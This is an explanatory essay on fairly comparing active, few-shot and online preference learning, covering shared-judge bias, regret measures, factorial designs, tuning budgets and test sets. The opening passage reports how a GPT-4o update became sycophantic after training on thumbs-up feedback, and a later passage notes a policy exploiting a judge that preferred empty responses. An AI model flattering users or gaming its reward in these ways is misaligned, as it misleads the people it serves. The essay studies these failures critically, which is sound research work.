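OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal and kept the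 other changes.

A thumbs-up is also weaker evidence than a comparison, because the user sees only one answer. Someone who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up might have preferred an honest one if they had seen both.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI, however, says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

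The update was a separate release, so OpenAI could return to the previous version. A system that learned from its users after every batch would have no single release to review or reverse. Its developers would have to save copies regularly and test them on something other than users' approval.

### When the same judge labels and evaluates

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and now calls that the wrong decision.

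The same problem arises whenever one judge both labels the training data and evaluates the result. Suppose training raises a response's true quality by 0.2 points and also gives it a layout that only this judge likes, which adds 0.8 points to the judge's score. The judge will prefer the new response 73% of the time, but people who don't care about the layout will prefer it 55% of the time. In an extreme case among Oh and colleagues' runs, the judge preferred empty responses.

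To measure the size of this effect, Dubois and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on their simulated annotators' labels. They then compared the policy and its starting model against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Judge | Starting model's win rate | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated annotators, without the random errors | 37% | 47% |
| People | 44% | 43% |

The improvement was ten points when simulated annotators judged the outputs and zero when people did. A policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did better with people, at 50%, and one trained on human labels reached 55%. But the same pool of crowdworkers, who tended to prefer longer answers, provided both the human labels and the human evaluations, so part of that 55% may reflect their particular preferences.

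Using a different language model as the final judge may not help much. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, much more often than people did, so a second model may share many of the first one's biases. In a test on advertisements in chatbot responses, *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight language models predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. If the errors of eight judges have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging their verdicts is less accurate than averaging those of two independent judges.

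As with Asghari and colleagues' simulator, a shared judge may favour whichever method learns its quirks fastest, which could be an active learner that asks about many close pairs. When two responses are equally good, a language model may consistently pick one because of some quirk, but a person may pick at random, so human annotators would have given mostly random labels to the same pairs.

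## How to compare the settings fairly

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same summarization method in the active, online and few-shot settings. Their results can't show which setting works best, because too much else changed from one setting to the next. The study is still a good starting point for designing a fair comparison.

The experiments used three datasets: US bills, stories from the Reddit forum TIFU and Japanese news articles. For each dataset, 5,000 of the training documents served as prior data, and the new documents (up to 320, or four in the few-shot setting) came from a separate set. The simulated annotator chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. In 10% of cases it picked at random instead, so about 5% of its answers were wrong.

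In each setting, the experiments compared several ways of using the prior data during training. The baseline trained only on new documents. A second version added old documents at random, a third added the old documents whose summaries had the lowest rewards, and a fourth added the old documents most similar to the new ones. All results are averages over five runs.

- **Active.** On Reddit stories, the version that added similar documents reached a ROUGE-1 score (based on single words) of 28.6 after 64 interactions, against 26.0 for the baseline. On US bills, the scores were 30.3 and 29.4 after 96 interactions. Adding old documents at random was worse than adding none.
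- **Few-shot.** The baseline didn't improve in the first few interactions and later got worse. Both selective versions had improved clearly after four interactions. Random old documents did harm here too.
- **Online.** Adding similar documents gave the highest score throughout. The baseline did well at first but became unstable and declined.

Within a setting, these versions differed only in which old documents they used, so the study is good evidence about how to reuse prior data. It isn't good evidence for ranking the settings. The online experiment covered only Reddit stories, because of limited computing power, while the other two covered all three datasets. The paper says the active learner chooses the most informative documents, but it gives no formula for informativeness and doesn't test the active setting with randomly chosen new documents. ROUGE supplied both the labels and the final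 scores, so the shared-judge problem applies. Nguyen and colleagues also say they aimed for the best performance on "the whole online dataset", the source of the training documents, so the scores may include documents the summarizer had already trained on.

Giving each setting the same number of interactions wouldn't make the comparison fair. Sixty-four comparisons can cover 64 documents in the online setting, but only four in a few-shot setting that uses 16 comparisons per document.

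### Each setting has its own measure of success

Researchers usually judge active learning by plotting quality against the number of labels and comparing the curve with one for random selection. As *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) explains, studies then tend to report either the labels saved in reaching a target quality or the quality gained at a fixed budget.

For few-shot learning, the natural measure is average quality after k comparisons, taken over many unseen people or items. The average matters because a method can easily do well by chance on one person with eight answers.

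Online learning is usually judged by regret, the total quality lost while learning. A comparison involves two responses, so the regret has to count both. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives a common definition, which for one comparison of A and B is

regret = ½ · [(P(best beats A) − ½) + (P(best beats B) − ½)]

If the best response would beat A 60% of the time and B 80% of the time, the regret from comparing A with B is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. The regret is zero when the learner compares the best response with itself, but the learner learns nothing from doing so. The most informative comparison can be among the worst for regret. In the earlier example with four responses, an ensemble learned most from comparing C with D, the two bad ones.

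*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies this conflict for a learner that tries one option at a time. It distinguishes cumulative regret, the total lost during learning, from simple regret, which is how much worse the option recommended at the end is than the best one. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because every patient given the worse treatment suffers. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares about simple regret, since only the final product goes on sale.

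They prove that a method with a better guarantee on cumulative regret has a worse limit on simple regret. For at least three options with yes-or-no outcomes, and for some ordering of those options,

simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · exp(−D · ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, D is a constant that depends on the options, and ε(n) describes how fast the cumulative regret may grow over n rounds. The slowest possible growth is logarithmic. With D = 1, the lower limit on simple regret then shrinks as 1/n, so going from 100 to 1,000 rounds reduces it tenfold. Trying all the options equally often lets simple regret fall exponentially. If it fell like exp(−0.01n), the same extra rounds would reduce it about 8,000-fold. This advantage appears only in the long run. Bubeck and colleagues found that methods designed for low cumulative regret can make better final recommendations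 when n is small or moderate.

Preference learning includes both kinds of problem. When a paid annotator reads a bad summary, the developer loses a minute of the annotator's time, as in the cosmetics test. When a chat service collects comparisons from its users, each bad response goes to someone who wanted help. If the learner can choose whether to ask, we also need to count its questions, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) measures regret and the number of labels separately.

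The measures can rank the same two methods differently. Suppose each method trains for four rounds with equal numbers of labels, and the best available policy has a win rate of 0.9. For simplicity, regret here is the shortfall from 0.9.

| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates after each round | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 |
| Win rate after the first round | **0.5** | 0.4 |
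| Rounds needed to reach 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of the four win rates | **2.6** | 2.45 |
| Regret | **1.0** | 1.15 |
| Final win rate | 0.8 | **0.85** |

Method 1 is better for few-shot and online learning, method 2 has the better final policy, and both need the same number of labels to reach 0.7. If we stop training here and deploy both policies, method 2 makes up its extra regret after three more rounds of use. The choice therefore depends on how long we will use the policy.

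In a real experiment, researchers also can't calculate regret from test win rates alone. Asghari and colleagues tested their policy on its most probable responses, but the annotator saw sampled responses that the system had picked for disagreement, and those may have been worse. To measure regret, researchers have to score the responses that annotators saw.

### A factorial experiment

"Active", "few-shot" and "online" describe choices that a study can vary independently, so a factorial experiment can test every combination. With two options for each choice, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. Using five seeds per cell requires 40 runs.

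| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random | Active |
| Policy updates | One, after all labels are in | Many, one after each batch |
| Starting model | Generic | Adapted |

Nguyen and colleagues' task would suit this design. Suppose the new task is to summarize US bills, and each run has 320 comparisons in 20 batches of 16. For each batch, 64 bills arrive. Random selection draws 16 of them, while active selection takes the 16 that score highest on a published acquisition formula. Both methods choose from the same 64 bills, so neither has better material.

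In the cells with many policy updates, the current policy generates the summaries. In the cells with one, the starting policy generates them all and is trained once at the end. The reward model is updated after every batch in all eight cells, because otherwise an active learner with one policy update would have to choose all its questions before any were answered.

Both starting models should train on the same prior data, such as comparisons of summaries of a dozen other kinds of text. The generic model pools these comparisons and trains on them in the ordinary way. The adapted model learns from them how to adapt quickly, for instance by meta-learning. If only the adapted model had the prior data, its advantage might come from the extra labels. A study of personal taste would test adaptation to new people instead of a new type of document.

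The following win rates are invented, but they show what the design can reveal.

| Starting model | Policy updates | Random selection | Active selection | Gain from active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | One | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Generic | Many | 70% | 71% | 1 point |
| Adapted | One | 66% | 69% | 3 points |
| Adapted | Many | 72% | 72% | 0 points |

A study that compared the three settings by name would test only three of these cells. Active learning alone would score 66%, online learning alone 70% and adaptation alone 66%, so online learning would look best. The full table also shows that active selection adds 4.5 points on average with one policy update but only 0.5 with many. A team that trains offline would therefore benefit from actively selecting its comparisons, while one that already trains online could skip the extra computation that selection requires.

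*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) argues that such dependencies explain many of the contradictions in active learning research. Most earlier studies varied one or two choices and fixed the rest arbitrarily, so their conclusions depended on the fixed choices. The survey instead tested a grid of over 4.6 million combinations on classification tasks, which took about 3.6 million CPU hours. The grid included several implementations of the same selection rules, and the survey reports that the choice of implementation had a surprising influence on the results. Researchers studying preferences can't run a grid of that size, but they can publish their code.

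The factorial design also uses its runs efficiently. Half of the 40 runs use active selection, so the estimate of its average effect compares 20 runs with the other 20. If runs in the same cell have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate is about ±1.9 points. Comparing only two cells, with five runs each, gives about ±4.4 points.

Differences between effects are harder to measure. In the invented table, the gain from active selection is four points larger with one policy update than with many. The interval for that difference is about ±3.9 points, so the experiment would only just detect it. Five seeds are therefore a minimum, especially if some runs might collapse. In one setting where Oh and colleagues saw runs collapse, the change in benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If win rates varied that much, the intervals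 would be more than five times as wide. Giving all eight cells the same bills in the same order for each seed removes some of this noise.

This design can't distinguish the effect of updating the policy more often from the effect of using summaries from a more recent policy, because both change when the number of updates increases. A third condition, with many updates on summaries from the starting policy, would separate the two effects but require 20 more runs.

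### Tuning uses labels too

Label budgets are equal only if they include the labels used to choose a method's settings. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three situations that researchers had all called few-shot learning.

- In **tuned few-shot learning**, the model trains on a few examples, but the researchers choose its settings with many more.
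- In **multi-distribution few-shot learning**, the settings come from other tasks.
- In **true few-shot learning**, the few examples have to serve for both training and tuning.

In one study, researchers tested how well a prompt can be chosen without extra examples. Language models answered factual questions after seeing five examples, and the researchers chose among up to 16 wordings of the prompt. When they used only those five examples to choose, the selected wording was 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best one. For most models, it beat the average wording only about 56% of the time.

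Fine-tuning also scores higher when its settings are chosen with a large validation set. ADAPET, a leading few-shot method, averaged 77.2 on a set of language tasks when Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings this way. When they used only the 32 training examples to choose, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection method. Choosing the settings at random would have given 73.9. Their preliminary analysis suggests that beating a random choice takes several thousand examples.

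These tasks had correct answers, and noisy comparisons are unlikely to be a better guide for tuning. Developers can't expect to tune much with 320 comparisons, let alone with four documents. Nguyen and colleagues tested adding one or four old documents on the Reddit data, then added one in all their experiments, including those on Reddit. Their counts of interactions don't include the comparisons used in that test.

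Tuning takes even more labels with active learning. To compare three acquisition rules on a new task, a developer has to let each rule choose its own comparisons, so a project with a budget of 320 labels would need 960. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) calls this the validation paradox, because the test would use up the labels that active learning was meant to save. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of practitioners, reports that, as a result, a set-up chosen in advance can turn out worse than random sampling.

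Lüth and colleagues recommend choosing all the settings on development tasks, then testing them unchanged on "roll-out" tasks that played no part in the choice. They did this for image classification, with three development datasets and two roll-out datasets. On one roll-out dataset, two acquisition rules did worse than random selection with some training methods. Lüth and colleagues say the development data couldn't have predicted this failure. In the summarization study, the developers could choose settings on Reddit posts and news articles, then use them unchanged on bills. The paper should then describe this as multi-distribution few-shot learning.

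Random selection should be tuned as carefully as the active methods. Lüth and colleagues tuned three training settings and reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labelled images, while models in an earlier study had needed 1,000. A poorly tuned baseline could therefore make an active method appear to save labels when tuning the baseline would have saved as many.

But their own tuning also required labels, because it used a validation set five times as large as the initial training set. If the images came from a ten-class dataset, as the accuracy suggests, the validation set added 250 labels. The total is then 450 labels against 1,000, so the saving is about twofold instead of fivefold.

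### Test sets that no method has chosen

The labels an active learner collects are a poor guide to its performance, because the learner chooses which cases are labeled. Suppose 80% of bills are routine and 20% are complicated. The trained policy's summaries beat the baseline's for 75% of routine bills and 45% of complicated ones, so its true win rate is 69%. A learner that prefers uncertain cases might select 80% complicated bills, on which the policy would win only 51% of comparisons. A learner that picked only routine bills would show a win rate of 75% for the same policy.

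Weighting the results could correct this if every bill had a known, nonzero chance of selection. But a rule that always takes the 16 highest-scoring bills gives the others no chance, so weighting can't recover the missing information. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed existing ways to estimate a classifier's performance from actively chosen labels and found none of them reliable.

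The safest approach is to draw the test set at random before training begins and withhold it from every learner. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) reserved a random 20% of each of its text classification datasets this way. All 40 policies in the factorial experiment should summarize the same test bills, and their summaries should be compared with the same baseline. If each policy were compared with its own starting model instead, policies trained from a good adapted model would be at a disadvantage because their baseline would be harder to beat.

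Testing may require more human labels than training. The 40 runs use 12,800 training comparisons, but judging each final policy on 400 bills takes 16,000, and testing at five points along each learning curve takes 80,000.

Choosing test items carefully can reduce this number if the method corrects for the choice. In Neyman allocation, a standard sampling method, researchers divide the items into groups and label more items from large groups and from those where results vary most. They then weight each group's result by its share of all items. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses one model to estimate where another's results will vary. On one benchmark, this gave the same accuracy with 144 labels as uniform sampling did with 200.

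Another way to save human labels is to combine them with an automated judge. Suppose the judge gives a policy a win rate of 70% on all 400 test bills. On a random 100 of those bills, the win rate is 71% according to the judge and 64% according to people. The judge seems to overestimate the win rate by seven points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 63%. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive raters. In its experiments, sending a fixed share of items to the expensive rater always improved substantially on the baselines. Choosing which items to send can do better, but it requires good estimates of where the cheap rater is likely to be wrong.

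The human judges should be people who didn't label the training data. There should be many of them, because when tastes differ, the sample size is the number of judges rather than the number of judgments.

### Annotator time and computing

The same number of labels can take different amounts of time. Suppose a random pair takes a minute to judge, and an actively chosen pair takes 90 seconds because the summaries are harder to tell apart. In eight hours, an annotator can judge 480 random pairs or 320 chosen ones. To break even, active selection would have to get the same results with a third fewer labels. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* likewise criticizes studies that count samples and ignore how much the cost of annotating them varies.

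Annotators' waiting time also costs money. Nguyen and colleagues' system took about 2 hours and 50 minutes to run 64 interactions on Reddit stories with the similar-document method, not counting any time for a person to answer. An annotator who spent one minute on each judgement and waited for every update would be paid for almost four hours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training while the annotator reads, which would save at most about an hour. Gonsior and colleagues excluded any combination that took more than five minutes per cycle, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break.

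The study should list paid time and computing separately from the label count, because their prices differ from one team to another. Adding similar old documents took Nguyen and colleagues an extra 30 minutes of computing on Reddit stories and 50 minutes on US bills. That may not be worthwhile for a team with volunteer annotators and one old graphics card, but the added expense would be negligible for a team that pays lawyers to compare summaries of bills.

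### Learning curves and side effects

The ranking of methods can change with the labeling budget, so a comparison at a single budget can be misleading. Active learners sometimes do worse than random selection when they have few labels, because the model that chooses the questions is still poor. This is called the cold-start problem. *nnActive* (2025), a framework for testing active learning on three-dimensional medical images, points out that a study has to test several budgets to detect this problem, while earlier studies in that field usually tested one.

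The factorial study could test its policies after 16, 32, 64, 128 and 320 comparisons. The early points would show how well the adapted models do with few labels, and the whole curve would show whether active selection helps early, late or not at all. In the cells with one policy update, each point would need a separate copy of the starting policy, trained on all the comparisons up to that point.

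Batch size can also determine whether active selection works. In one of Lüth and colleagues' experiments, an acquisition rule based on information gain did worse than random selection with large batches, but about as well as random selection with batches of 50. Smaller batches made little difference to the other rules. Researchers who find no benefit from active selection with batches of 16 should therefore repeat the active conditions with another batch size before drawing a general conclusion.

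Win rates should be reported alongside tests of general ability, since a policy can win more comparisons while losing general ability. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, active selection preserved benchmark accuracy better than random selection for every model Oh and colleagues tested in that setting, but random selection had higher win rates. A single combined score would have hidden this trade-off.

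Finally, comparisons chosen by one model may later be used to train another. Lowell and colleagues let one text classifier select training examples and then trained a different type of classifier on them. By our count of their results for uncertainty sampling, the chosen examples led to higher accuracy than random ones in 17 of 24 cases when the same type of model chose the examples and trained on them, but in only 20 of 48 when the types differed. Many of the differences were under a percentage point, so these counts are a rough guide. On a second task, finding names in text, the chosen examples did at least as well as random ones in all eight cases where the types differed.

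Either pattern may not hold for preference data, but researchers can easily check without collecting new training labels. After the 40 runs, they can train a different language model on each set of comparisons and test it on the same bills. The result would matter most to a team that replaces its model every few months and wants to keep its data.

### What a study should report

The checklist below is written for the factorial experiment, but most of it applies to any comparison of the settings.

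| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Final quality, quality after k comparisons or regret, chosen before the first run |
| Labels | Every comparison requested, including ties, refusals, repeated questions and those used for tuning |
| Prior data | The number of earlier comparisons, who made them, and which starting models used them |
| Selection | The exact formula, the batch size, the number of candidates and the code |
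| Updates | How often the policy and the reward model each changed, and which policy wrote the responses |
| Tuning | Every setting tried for every method, including random selection, and how the final ones were chosen |
| Test set | How it was drawn, and how many times anyone evaluated a policy on it (Perez and colleagues recommend once) |
| Judges | Who labelled the training data, who judged the results, and how often people agreed with any automated judge |
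| Costs | Paid annotator hours, including waiting, and computing hours for generation, selection and training |
| Results | The full learning curve for every run, including collapsed ones, with intervals for the effects and their interactions |
| Side effects | Changes in general ability and response length, with sample responses from each cell |
| Reuse | How well a different model learns from the same comparisons |
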